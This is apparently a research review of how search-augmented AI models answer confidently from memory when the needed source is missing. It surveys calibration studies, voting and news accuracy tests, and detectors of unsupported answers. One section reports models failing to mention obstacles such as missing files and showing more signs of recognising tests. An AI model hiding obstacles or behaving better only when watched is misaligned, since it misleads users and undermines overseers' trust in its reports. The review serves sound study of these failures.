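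Training can't easily explain all of it. The researchers ran a similar comparison on maths problems, with a tool that runs code instead of search. On one set of problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.971 without the tool to 0.890 after reinforcement learning. Maths and trivia differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search usually returns results whether or not they contain the answer. They suggest that the model then treats searching as "due diligence" and mistakes word overlap between the query and a passage for evidence. This explanation fits the results, but the pilot did not test it.

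The pilot also doesn't show that search made the model worse calibrated overall. On Natural Questions, trained search raised confidence in the wrong answers by 7 points and accuracy by 28. If the model's average confidence from memory was about 0.88, as it was for these wrong answers, it exceeded accuracy by about 72 points. With trained search, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528, or about 53 points. The same rough comparison on HotpotQA gives 67 points from memory and 70 with search. Users of the searching model would therefore get fewer wrong answers, but those answers would sound a little more certain.

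Another result from the paper matters more for weakly indexed pages. On questions from a third dataset, SimpleQA-verified, the trained 3-billion-parameter model answered 34.8% correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% with a commercial web search service. Its calibration scores with the Wikipedia copy imply an average confidence of about 95%, so its confidence could have been at most about 5 points higher with the commercial service, although accuracy more than doubled. The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its search system could find the answers. It was somewhat better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.702 on the Wikipedia copy.

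Xuan and colleagues also cite two earlier benchmarks of web-searching agents, which found higher calibration errors in models with tools than in models without them. Evidence from forecasting is more favourable to search. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to forecast 150 events on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on questions such as election results and economic figures. The models made forecasts at five points in each market's life, with and without search. The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

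skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score).

A positive score means the model beat the market. Search improved the overall skill score of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59. It made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

Search helped all ten models with questions about the economy but made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, at −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search. Every model did worse than the market on politics even with search, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the relevant information may be harder to recover from the public web. If so, political forecasts, like questions about obscure speeches, depend on information that is hard to find. These results are uncertain because each category contains few markets.

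These findings are compatible with the pilot. A Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration, so search can improve forecasts on average while making some wrong answers more confident. Forecasting also requires the model to give a probability, which may make it consider its uncertainty more than it would when answering a question about what someone said. More reasoning may not bring the same benefit as more information. Lee and colleagues cite Lacombe and colleagues (2025) as evidence that deeper reasoning can make calibration worse.

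### No error when the page is missing

A search that finds no sign of a change can be a good reason for confidence, but only if it would probably have found the change. In the grace-period example, suppose that before searching the model considers it equally likely that the chair kept the six-month period and that the chair changed it. It finds the rule and some commentary, with no mention of a change. Let d be the probability that the search would have revealed a change if there had been one. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence,

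probability of six months = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 1 ÷ (2 − d).

If every newspaper would have reported a change, d might be 0.9, and the model should be 91% confident in the six-month answer. If the change appeared only in a poorly indexed speech, d might be 0.1, and the model should be only 53% confident. It could receive the same pages in both cases. To set its confidence correctly, it has to estimate how well the search engine covers this regulator's speeches, and the results give it little information about that. A model that has learned to trust searches about widely reported news will be overconfident here.

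A failed page load may not produce an error either. If the regulator's FAQ page loads with only its menu and footer, as many of the pages Zhang fetched did, the model could infer that the answers are missing, but it receives no error message.

Even when software detects a failure, the user may not find out. A search tool might pass on only the pages that loaded, so that nothing in the model's input shows that the speech was among the results. Or the tool might return an error that the model leaves out of its reply. In either case, the user sees links to the pages that loaded and no sign that the most relevant one failed to load.

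### Leaving known obstacles out of the reply

Some models fail to report obstacles even when the signs are clear. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

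The effect of the instructions suggests that the models could often report the obstacle but didn't by default. The incentive Kalai and colleagues describe may contribute, since a grader who looks only for a finished result has no reason to reward a model for admitting that a file was missing. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI's result does not establish it.

The problem may also be more common in ordinary use than in tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the models' safety report, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of omissions will be too low. Mowshowitz therefore sees similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

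OpenAI treats such omissions as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on a test called "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, includes a test called "Broken Search Tool" under the heading "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". Both tests also appear in OpenAI's October report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

A broken search tool is closer to the missing speech than a missing file is, but a tool that fails openly gives the model something definite to report. The model has no such failure to report when the search engine works but doesn't have the speech. It could therefore report every broken tool and still give the six-month answer without a warning.

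General progress on honesty does not guarantee that a model will say when it has answered from memory. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model deceived much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities, but noted that the deception measure covered only one aspect of honesty. The next Astra model, released in November, was worse at mentioning obstacles.

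### How a citation can hide the gap

A link can make an unsupported answer look checked. "The chair announced a six-month grace period" contains three claims: that firms have a grace period, that it lasts six months, and that the chair announced it. A citation to the rule supports the first two but provides no evidence for the third, which is the one the user asked about.

A quick check is unlikely to reveal this, because the link leads to a page on the regulator's own site that contains the figure. Users would discover the problem only if they noticed that the page never mentions the chair's announcement. If the reply had contained no link, they might have searched for the speech themselves.

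The cited page is official, accurate and on the right subject, but it isn't enough to support the answer, and an ordinary link doesn't show that. If the page didn't contain the figure at all, a user could detect the problem by looking for the figure.

When one sentence gives both the rule's figure and the chair's name, a link at the end appears to support both. Splitting the sentence would leave the link beside the figure only, showing that the name has none.

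More links can make the problem worse. Suppose the reply cites the rule and four law firms' notes, all of which give six months. The law firms took the figure from the rule, so the five links are one piece of evidence about the rule and none about the speech, even though they look like five sources agreeing. Publication dates may help a reader notice this, because a page published before the speech cannot report what the chair said in it.

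## Error rates on official guidance, voting information and news

Few researchers have tested chatbots specifically on speeches or FAQ pages. The closest tests use government guidance, voting rules and news articles. One tested models without search, so its results show how accurate the models are from memory alone. The others graded chatbots that could search. Their results show how often users got wrong information, but seldom whether a missing page caused the error.

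### Government guidance from memory

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions people ask about benefits, tax, immigration and other public services. They collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model turn them into 22,066 pairs of questions and answers, worded like posts in online forums. They put 7,355 of the questions to eleven models, without search, though the four ChatGPT models answered only a sample of 500.

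A helper model split each reply into single claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. If the expected answer has K facts and the reply makes N claims, of which S are supported, then

precision = S ÷ N,

recall = S ÷ K, but never more than 1,

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The models' median scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, so their memory of official guidance looks good. For comparison, a reply with ten claims, eight of them supported, would score 0.89 against an expected answer with eight facts.

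Their mean scores were lower, at 0.75 to 0.87, because some replies scored very low. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 and a mean of 0.81. If about 85% of its replies scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero, that would produce the same mean and nearly the spread that Majithia and colleagues report, though the real distribution is surely less tidy. A low score doesn't always mean a reply is false, since a true claim counts as unsupported if the expected answer leaves it out.

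The models abstained on between 0% and 1.37% of the questions. Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a model that remembered all the guidance should never abstain. But ChatGPT 5.2 abstained on only one of its 500 questions, even though about 75 of its replies may have scored close to zero. Giving the models three sample answers to imitate made most of them abstain slightly more often, but none went above 1.58%.

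These rates leave out some warnings because the classifier that detected abstentions counted replies that rejected the question's premise, but not replies that answered and added a disclaimer or advice to consult an expert. The classifier also wrongly flagged about one in 150 valid answers as abstentions. Only Kimi-K2, at 1.37%, abstained significantly more often than that.

When most of a model's answers are right, users have trouble learning that some are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and a user checks five answers, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The user will probably find no errors and may stop checking. If the model then answers a sixth question incorrectly from memory, that answer will read like the other five.

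The scores are probably too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a median of 0.92, and its replies made on average about 17 more claims than the expected answers had facts. If an expected answer had 10 facts and the reply made 27 claims, a score of 0.92 would require the judge to accept about 23 of the claims as supported by those 10 facts. Some replies repeated claims, and each repetition can count as supported, which would explain part of this. The judge may also have accepted claims too easily. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also tested and got a higher mean score than Gemini 3 Flash and all four ChatGPT models. However, human reviewers who checked a sample mostly agreed with its judgments.

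GOV.UK guidance is also easy for models to answer questions about from memory. Majithia and colleagues cite evidence that the site is an important part of models' training data, and other sites often repeat its content. A speech published on only one page lacks these advantages, so a model that falls back on memory for a speech will probably do worse than these scores suggest.

### Voting rules with search on

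US election rules differ from state to state and often change between elections, so an answer from memory can easily be out of date. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, tested six models with web search in June 2026. The team asked questions that an election office's FAQ page answers, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", once in English and once in Spanish, for ten states. Analysts compared the answers with reference answers the team had compiled from official sources.

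Of the 900 English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. The team chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so nationwide error rates may be lower.

Some answers had no citations, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. This result comes closest of any in these tests to measuring silent fallback, but it is still indirect. A model can search and then cite nothing, the questions it answers without citations may be harder, and what an answer says can be correct even if the answer is graded incomplete. The result also concerns models that apparently did not search, whereas in the grace-period example the model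 searches and misses the speech.

One Arizona question, very close to that example, was about how long a voter has to fix a mail ballot if the signature doesn't match. The older law gave voters five business days after Election Day in elections that included a federal office, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days through 2026. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. A simple count from November 3 puts the old deadline at November 10 and the new one at November 8, so a voter who trusted the answer could have been two days late.

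de la Fuente and colleagues think that the models shared a lack of easily discoverable, up-to-date information on Arizona. The narrow gap between the best and worst models there supports this, because a weakness in one model's reading would not affect the others. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available and some models handled it badly. Neither pattern shows whether an old deadline came from an old page or from memory.

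The year a model assumes may be a better clue. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers. Either old search results or memory could cause this. The team reached DeepSeek through a developer interface, and if such an interface doesn't provide the date, the model has to infer it from its training.

The wording of a question also affected what the models reported. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check. So the models could usually find the exception but often left it out unless the user asked about the rule. If an FAQ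 page softens a rule, models are likely to leave that out in the same way.

The team also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as whether voting machines can flip votes. The models refuted 91% of these in English. They did better on well-known fraud stories than on vaguer worries, and de la Fuente and colleagues think press coverage and fact checks explain the difference. If they are right, we can infer little from this result about how models handle a statement that hardly anyone reported.

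The report describes a pattern of "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, without mentioning the conditions or changes, but it gives no separate rate for this. Its grading scheme also puts hedged answers in the same category as incomplete ones, so an answer that expressed uncertainty could get the same grade as one that left out a deadline.

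### Why the voting tests disagree

Other tests on voting questions have produced error rates from zero to more than a third. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the group Innovating for the Public Good put popular Google searches to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

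Such differences may depend on how the testers accessed each product as well as on the model. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models and warn that these may lack the instructions and election safeguards in the companies' own apps. They also note that partnerships between Anthropic, OpenAI and the election-information group Democracy Works may have improved answers since their test.

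Gardner also reports that 14% of English replies and 32% of Spanish replies to the same voting questions were a refusal, an error or no answer at all. These rates are far above the abstention rates in the GOV.UK test, but they combine deliberate refusals with technical failures. They also don't show whether the products declined the questions they would otherwise have got wrong, which is where abstaining helps most.

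At the other extreme, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI, collected in January and February 2026. A few months earlier, the error rates had been 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google AI. Part of the improvement is an artefact, because during the second round Google began to replace its written answers to election questions with lists of links, which make no statements that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers were lists of this kind. ChatGPT kept writing sentences and still made no errors, so its improvement looks real, though the round covered only three states. Many of its answers were still incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its lists.

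One result from States United suggests that chatbots are more likely to refer users to another source when a question clearly lacks a detail needed to answer it. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers about the user's nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. A chatbot cannot name the polling place without the user's address, so it has to refer the user elsewhere. A question about what a regulator's chair announced isn't missing any such detail, so the model can always give a number, even if it hasn't found the announcement.

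The highest rate comes from Forum AI, whose study covers news more broadly. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave to election questions had at least one factual error. Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one error. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The error may also be unrelated to the user's question. Gardner puts the share of answers that could mislead a voter at 5.9%. That share is a better measure of harm, but it depends more on the graders' judgment.

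### Quotations and attribution in news

For a question about a speech, the exact words and the identity of the speaker often matter more than the general facts. Tests on news questions come closest to measuring how often assistants get these details right. In a BBC study from February 2025, 13% of the quotations that AI assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article. In these cases the assistant had at least named a source for the words. An assistant that has found no text of a speech has nothing to copy from, so it is likely to alter or invent a larger share of its quotations.

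*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an international study by public broadcasters published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in October 2025, found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Results had improved somewhat since the BBC's earlier study. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

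Since sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems, some answers must have been broadly accurate but badly attributed. The composite answer in the grace-period example, which links to the rule, might be graded this way. The EBU's categories also include simpler sourcing faults, such as an answer with no source, so they don't show how many of the sourcing problems were of this kind.

States United cites another test, commissioned by *The New York Times* in early 2026, of whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the statements there. In 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, they did not. An unsupported statement can still be true if the model answered correctly from memory and cited a page that doesn't confirm it.

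None of these figures measures how often the assistants expressed doubt. The Tow Center tested this in March 2025 by giving chatbots extracts from news articles and asking them to identify the articles. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, so at least 119 of the 134 errors (89%) came without a warning. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since then. Identifying an article from an extract is also an unusual task, but like answering a question about a speech, it depends on finding one particular document, and related pages are no substitute.

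Researchers who test chatbots on news rarely trace errors to their causes. Suzgun and colleagues did so in their BBC news experiment and found that most errors came from failed retrieval, but they didn't measure how often the chatbots admitted finding nothing. The Tow Center counted missing warnings in its test but didn't separate failed searches from misread pages.

The tests define errors differently, so their rates can't be ranked against each other. A dash means there is no comparable rate of expressed doubt.

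| Test | Material | Search | Errors | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majithia and colleagues | GOV.UK guidance | Off | Mean scores of 0.75–0.87 out of 1 | 0–1.37% abstained |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules, in English | On | 12% outdated or wrong | Graded together with incomplete answers |
| Gardner | Voting rules | On | 13.9% outdated or wrong | 14% non-answers in English, including technical errors |
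| States United | Voting and candidates | On | 0% in early 2026 | – |
| BBC, February 2025 | Quotations from BBC articles | On | 13% altered or absent from the article | – |
| EBU | News | On | 20% with major accuracy problems | – |
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Identifying news articles (ChatGPT) | On | 67% | 7.5% |

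## Detecting answers that the sources do not support

Graders could count errors in the tests of official guidance, voting rules and news because they had the correct answers. An assistant in everyday use doesn't have them, so it needs some other sign that an answer lacks a source. Software can look for such signs before, during or after the model's answer, and a tester can measure how a whole system behaves when the source is missing. Most of the experiments below used encyclopedia questions, a few used invented news or medical cases, and none used speeches or FAQ pages.

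### Checking the passages before the model answers

The simplest check is a classifier that takes the question and the retrieved passages and outputs yes or no on whether the passages contain enough information to answer. Joren and colleagues built one by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions based on their definition of sufficient context, plus one worked example. It matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 cases, and on 87.0% without the example. With so few cases, the true accuracy with the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

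They also tried an entailment model, which tests whether a text supports a given answer. It reached 82.6%, but it needs the correct answer as an input, which a working assistant doesn't have. A classifier that needs less compute reached 87.8%. It read the passages in pieces and called the whole set sufficient if any one piece was, a shortcut that can fail when the answer combines facts from two pieces. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) compares the problem to the law of evidence, where relevance is a property of a single exhibit and sufficiency of the whole record.

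Checking every set of passages with a large model takes a lot of computation. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) built a lighter alternative called RINSE. They first confirmed that the answering model can't reliably tell for itself whether the passages are sufficient. They told 12 open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer, and they refused up to 29.7% of those whose documents contained it.

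RINSE adds up three scores. The last column below is a guess at how each would behave in the grace-period example.

| Score | What RINSE computes | Grace-period example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The best match in the passages for each short fragment of the question | Low, if no passage mentions an announcement by the chair |
| Answer span | The best candidate answer in any passage, compared with the option "no answer" | High, because "six months" looks like an answer |
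| Joint reading | How closely a small model's internal state, after reading the five best passages together, resembles its state for sufficient text | Hard to predict |

The software corrects each of the three scores for the number of passages, puts them on the same scale and weights them equally. It outputs a number, and the operator chooses the cutoff. The whole check takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

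The team tested RINSE on pairs of cases, one with enough text to answer and one without. They measured the share of pairs in which the case with enough text got the higher score, so 0.5 is chance. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.784 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna using the prompt from Joren and colleagues. This comparison somewhat favours RINSE because Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, which tied on 26–57% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half.

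Some of the datasets also contain clues unrelated to sufficiency. On one of them, counting the passages alone scored 0.891. When Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE's score on that dataset fell from 0.926 to 0.773, almost the same as Luna's 0.774. The two were also close on real search results, at 0.813 and 0.800.

On one dataset, the share of the question's words that appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from questions unrelated to the passage almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The score was 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A detector that does well on off-topic passages may therefore fail when the search returns a passage that is on the right subject but does not answer the question.

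The dataset closest to the case of a missing speech consists of invented news stories from which its makers removed a needed article but left related ones. RINSE scored 0.773 on it and Luna 0.676. The answer-span score was near chance, at 0.508, because the remaining articles still contained plausible answers, as the rule does with "six months". The coverage score alone did best, at 0.799. As a filter in front of the 12 models, RINSE reduced the share of questions with insufficient text that were answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also blocked some answers that the text supported.

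### Training confidence to change with the evidence

A judgment about the passages alone ignores what the model remembers. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, instead train a model to predict its own chance of success from whatever text it has. Their method, SuffiCE, shows a model the same question with different subsets of the evidence and samples ten answers for each subset. The share of correct answers becomes the training target. A separate prompt then asks the model to choose between A, answer now, and S, seek more information. The method reads the model's scores for the two letters before it writes either one:

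confidence = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of S)).

Training moves this confidence towards the measured success rate for each subset.

Ordinary calibration would not be enough. Suppose that a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the chair's speech and 10% of the time when it has only the rule. A constant confidence of 50% matches its average success, but it gives no warning when the speech is missing. Li and colleagues prove that the error splits into two parts. For one question with two sets of evidence, the formula is

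mean squared error = (average confidence − average success)² + (change in confidence − change in success)² ÷ 4.

In this example the first part is zero and the second is (0 − 0.8)² ÷ 4 = 0.16, so the entire error comes from ignoring the evidence.

The team tested four models on two sets of medical cases and one set of questions that require linking three paragraphs. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the same confidence reading before training, and it raised the AUROC by up to 0.16. When the model had only the first two of the three paragraphs a question needed, its confidence before training was 0.71, although it succeeded only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence was 0.16.

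One medical case shows the difference between suggestive and decisive evidence. A newborn has a blocked bowel, and an X-ray points to the blockage, but only a biopsy can show that the cause is Hirschsprung disease. Given only the history and the X-ray, the model got 4 of 10 diagnoses right, and its confidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. With the biopsy added, the model got all 10 right, and its confidence after training rose to 0.97.

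SuffiCE adapts less well to a new field. When the team trained it on one set of medical cases and tested it on the other, it still ranked cases better than the untrained reading, but its overall confidence stayed close to the success rate in the training data. In one direction this made it too cautious, and its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. A company that wanted reliable percentages for questions about regulators would probably need to train it on graded questions about regulators.

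SuffiCE also counts the model's memory as available information. If the model's memory includes the chair saying nine months, a well-trained confidence score should be high even though the search found nothing. The score is useful to someone who only wants the right answer, but it doesn't reveal that the model answered from memory without saying so.

How far a model's confidence in its memory can be trusted depends on the model. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a confidence probe to select the search queries that a model seemed best able to answer without searching. When Qwen3-32B answered from memory the 10% of queries it was most confident about, its score on HotpotQA fell by 0.6 points. Two fine-tuned versions of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered only their top 5% from memory, and their scores fell by 4.8 and 9.0 points.

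### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a small calculation on the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) built one in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* to look for a sign that a passage doesn't answer the question. They gave a model passages with answerable and unanswerable questions and recorded its internal state just before it began to reply. Subtracting the average state for answerable examples from the average for unanswerable ones gives a direction in the space of possible states. They repeated this for many layers and positions and kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the model's state.

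For a new question, the score is

score = (internal state) · (direction),

the dot product, which measures how far the state points that way. If the score is above a cutoff, the probe labels the question unanswerable. Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, which is good evidence that it affects their decisions and doesn't merely accompany them.

Tests on two open-weight models and four datasets gave F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 75.9–96.4%. A more conventional classifier, trained on the same kind of internal states, found slightly more of the unanswerable questions when tested on questions from the dataset it was trained on. On unfamiliar datasets, the share it found dropped by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the single direction. The best cutoff still varied between datasets, similar to how SuffiCE's scores kept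 their ranking but lost their calibration.

Two of the datasets resemble the case of the missing speech, because their unanswerable questions come with a paragraph on a similar subject instead of the right one. The dataset's label was wrong in 26% of the errors that Lavi and colleagues examined. In 24% of the cases labelled answerable, the answer appeared in the passage but not in connection with the question, just as "six months" appears in the rule but not as something the chair announced. A detector that flags such a case may be more accurate than the label.

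Probes can also look for other signs, such as how heavily a model draws on memory while writing, which ReDeEP measures. All these probes need access to the model's internal states, which commercial services don't normally provide. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for finding unsupported content, therefore includes both probes and separate judge models, one of which is a commercial model that sees only the text.

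### Comparing several sampled answers

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. They sampled ten answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "six months" and "half a year" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The measure is then

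semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers × ln(share of answers)).

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they differ more. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The models were older, such as LLaMA 2, and answered without retrieved text.

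Retrieved text can remove the disagreement that the measure depends on. The invented samples below are modeled on the earlier example, in which finding the rule made "six" much more likely as the next word.

| Situation | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 4 six months, 3 twelve, 2 three, 1 nine | 1.28 |
| Rule retrieved | 9 six months, 1 twelve | 0.33 |
| Rule retrieved, stronger pull towards its figure | 10 six months | 0 |

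A cutoff of 1 would flag only the first row, which is also the only row where the correct figure appears. In the last row, the model gives the same composite answer ten times, so it is scored as certain. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

Semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer when all the sampled answers mean the same thing, and this happens often. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven datasets. The share of wrong answers for which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial texts with easily confused entities. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.481 and 0.624, so on some datasets it was no better than chance.

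Part of the 99% may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and answers that differ in a single figure can have very similar embeddings. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.750 on the financial texts with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for the standard version. This suggests that at least some of the answers differed.

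They also measured how uncertain the model was about each word, which can reveal uncertainty even when every sampled answer is the same. Their simplest version scored between 0.560 and 0.812 with GPT-5.4. But when all the samples agreed on a wrong answer, this word-level uncertainty was lower than for a typical right answer in 21–56% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that word-level measures in general track how confidently a model writes, so a well-practised "I don't know" looks as confident as a fact.

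Sampling is more useful for details that the retrieved pages don't specify. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions disagreed. In a made-up account of the chair's speech, this method might flag the month, which the model would change from sample to sample, but not the six-month figure. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a similar method, sorting 25 new samples by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither.

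Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under some rewordings from errors that persist under every rewording. Rewording could help if the model had learned the nine-month figure but failed to recall it. If the figure is in neither the model's memory nor the retrieved pages, rewording can produce it only by luck or by triggering a better search. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer probes that estimate the entropy signal with less computation because they don't need repeated sampling, but a probe trained to predict entropy would presumably miss the same composites.

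### Checking the finished answer claim by claim

A checker can also split a finished answer into claims and compare each with the retrieved text. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI advice about leases, does this for every claim that could affect what the user does next, such as a deadline, an amount or a legal duty. It labels each as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the cited evidence, and the score is

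evidence support = fully supported claims ÷ all such claims.

The paper also distinguishes whether a cited document can be found, whether it applies to the legal issue, and whether it supports the claim.

The earlier invented sentence was "Speaking in March, the chair announced a six-month grace period, saying that firms needed 'time to get this right'." A checker with the rule and the commentary might label it as follows.

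| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The grace period is six months | Supported by the rule |
| The chair announced it | Unsupported |
| The chair spoke in March | Unsupported |
| The chair said firms needed "time to get this right" | Unsupported |

The evidence support is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Unlike semantic entropy, this check compares the sentence with the pages instead of with other samples, so it still works if the model repeats the sentence ten times.

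The result depends on how the checker divides the sentence into claims. In *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two judges check each concrete claim in an answer, such as a number, name or date, against the responses the system received from its tools. This works well for catching invented values, but the claim has to keep "six months" and the chair's name together. If a checker looked for them separately, the composite could pass, because "six months" is in the rule and a law firm's note may well name the chair.

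Checkers also struggle to recognise when evidence is missing. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in one fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on cases with insufficient evidence or on cases with conflicting evidence. In the RINSE experiments, a check of whether the passages supported a generated answer scored 0.517 on the invented news, close to chance. The check used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

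Even a perfect checker would flag some true statements as unsupported, such as an answer of "nine months" that the model remembered correctly after the search missed the speech. The label is accurate, but a user who reads it as "false" will reject a correct answer. A wider search might find the speech and settle the matter, but it could also miss it again if the speech is weakly indexed.

### Planting questions that the documents cannot answer

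Testers can measure how often a system answers without a source by asking questions whose answers they know are missing from its documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) did this with three commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. All three were given the same collection, with one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions. A check then showed that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. The researchers left these gaps in place and asked every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product in which the documents couldn't support an answer.

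| Product | Answered without a source | Of those, factually correct | Accuracy when answering any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 98.0% |
| Google Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 97.0% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would miss the difference in the first. Of the 74 answers without a source, 45 (61%) were correct, so a test that graded only for truth would have passed most of them. The questions were about public facts, which models often remember. Answering from memory would probably produce many more false answers about a company's private files, though the test didn't cover that.

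The three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest rate. But they released their records, and their product didn't lead on their main score, which subtracts four points for a wrong or unsupported answer. The gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is one question out of 18, so the test supports only the contrast between Gemini and the other two. The 54 trials are also less precise than 54 separate questions would be, because the repeats gave nearly the same results. With the 18 questions as the sample, CustomGPT.ai's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 39%.

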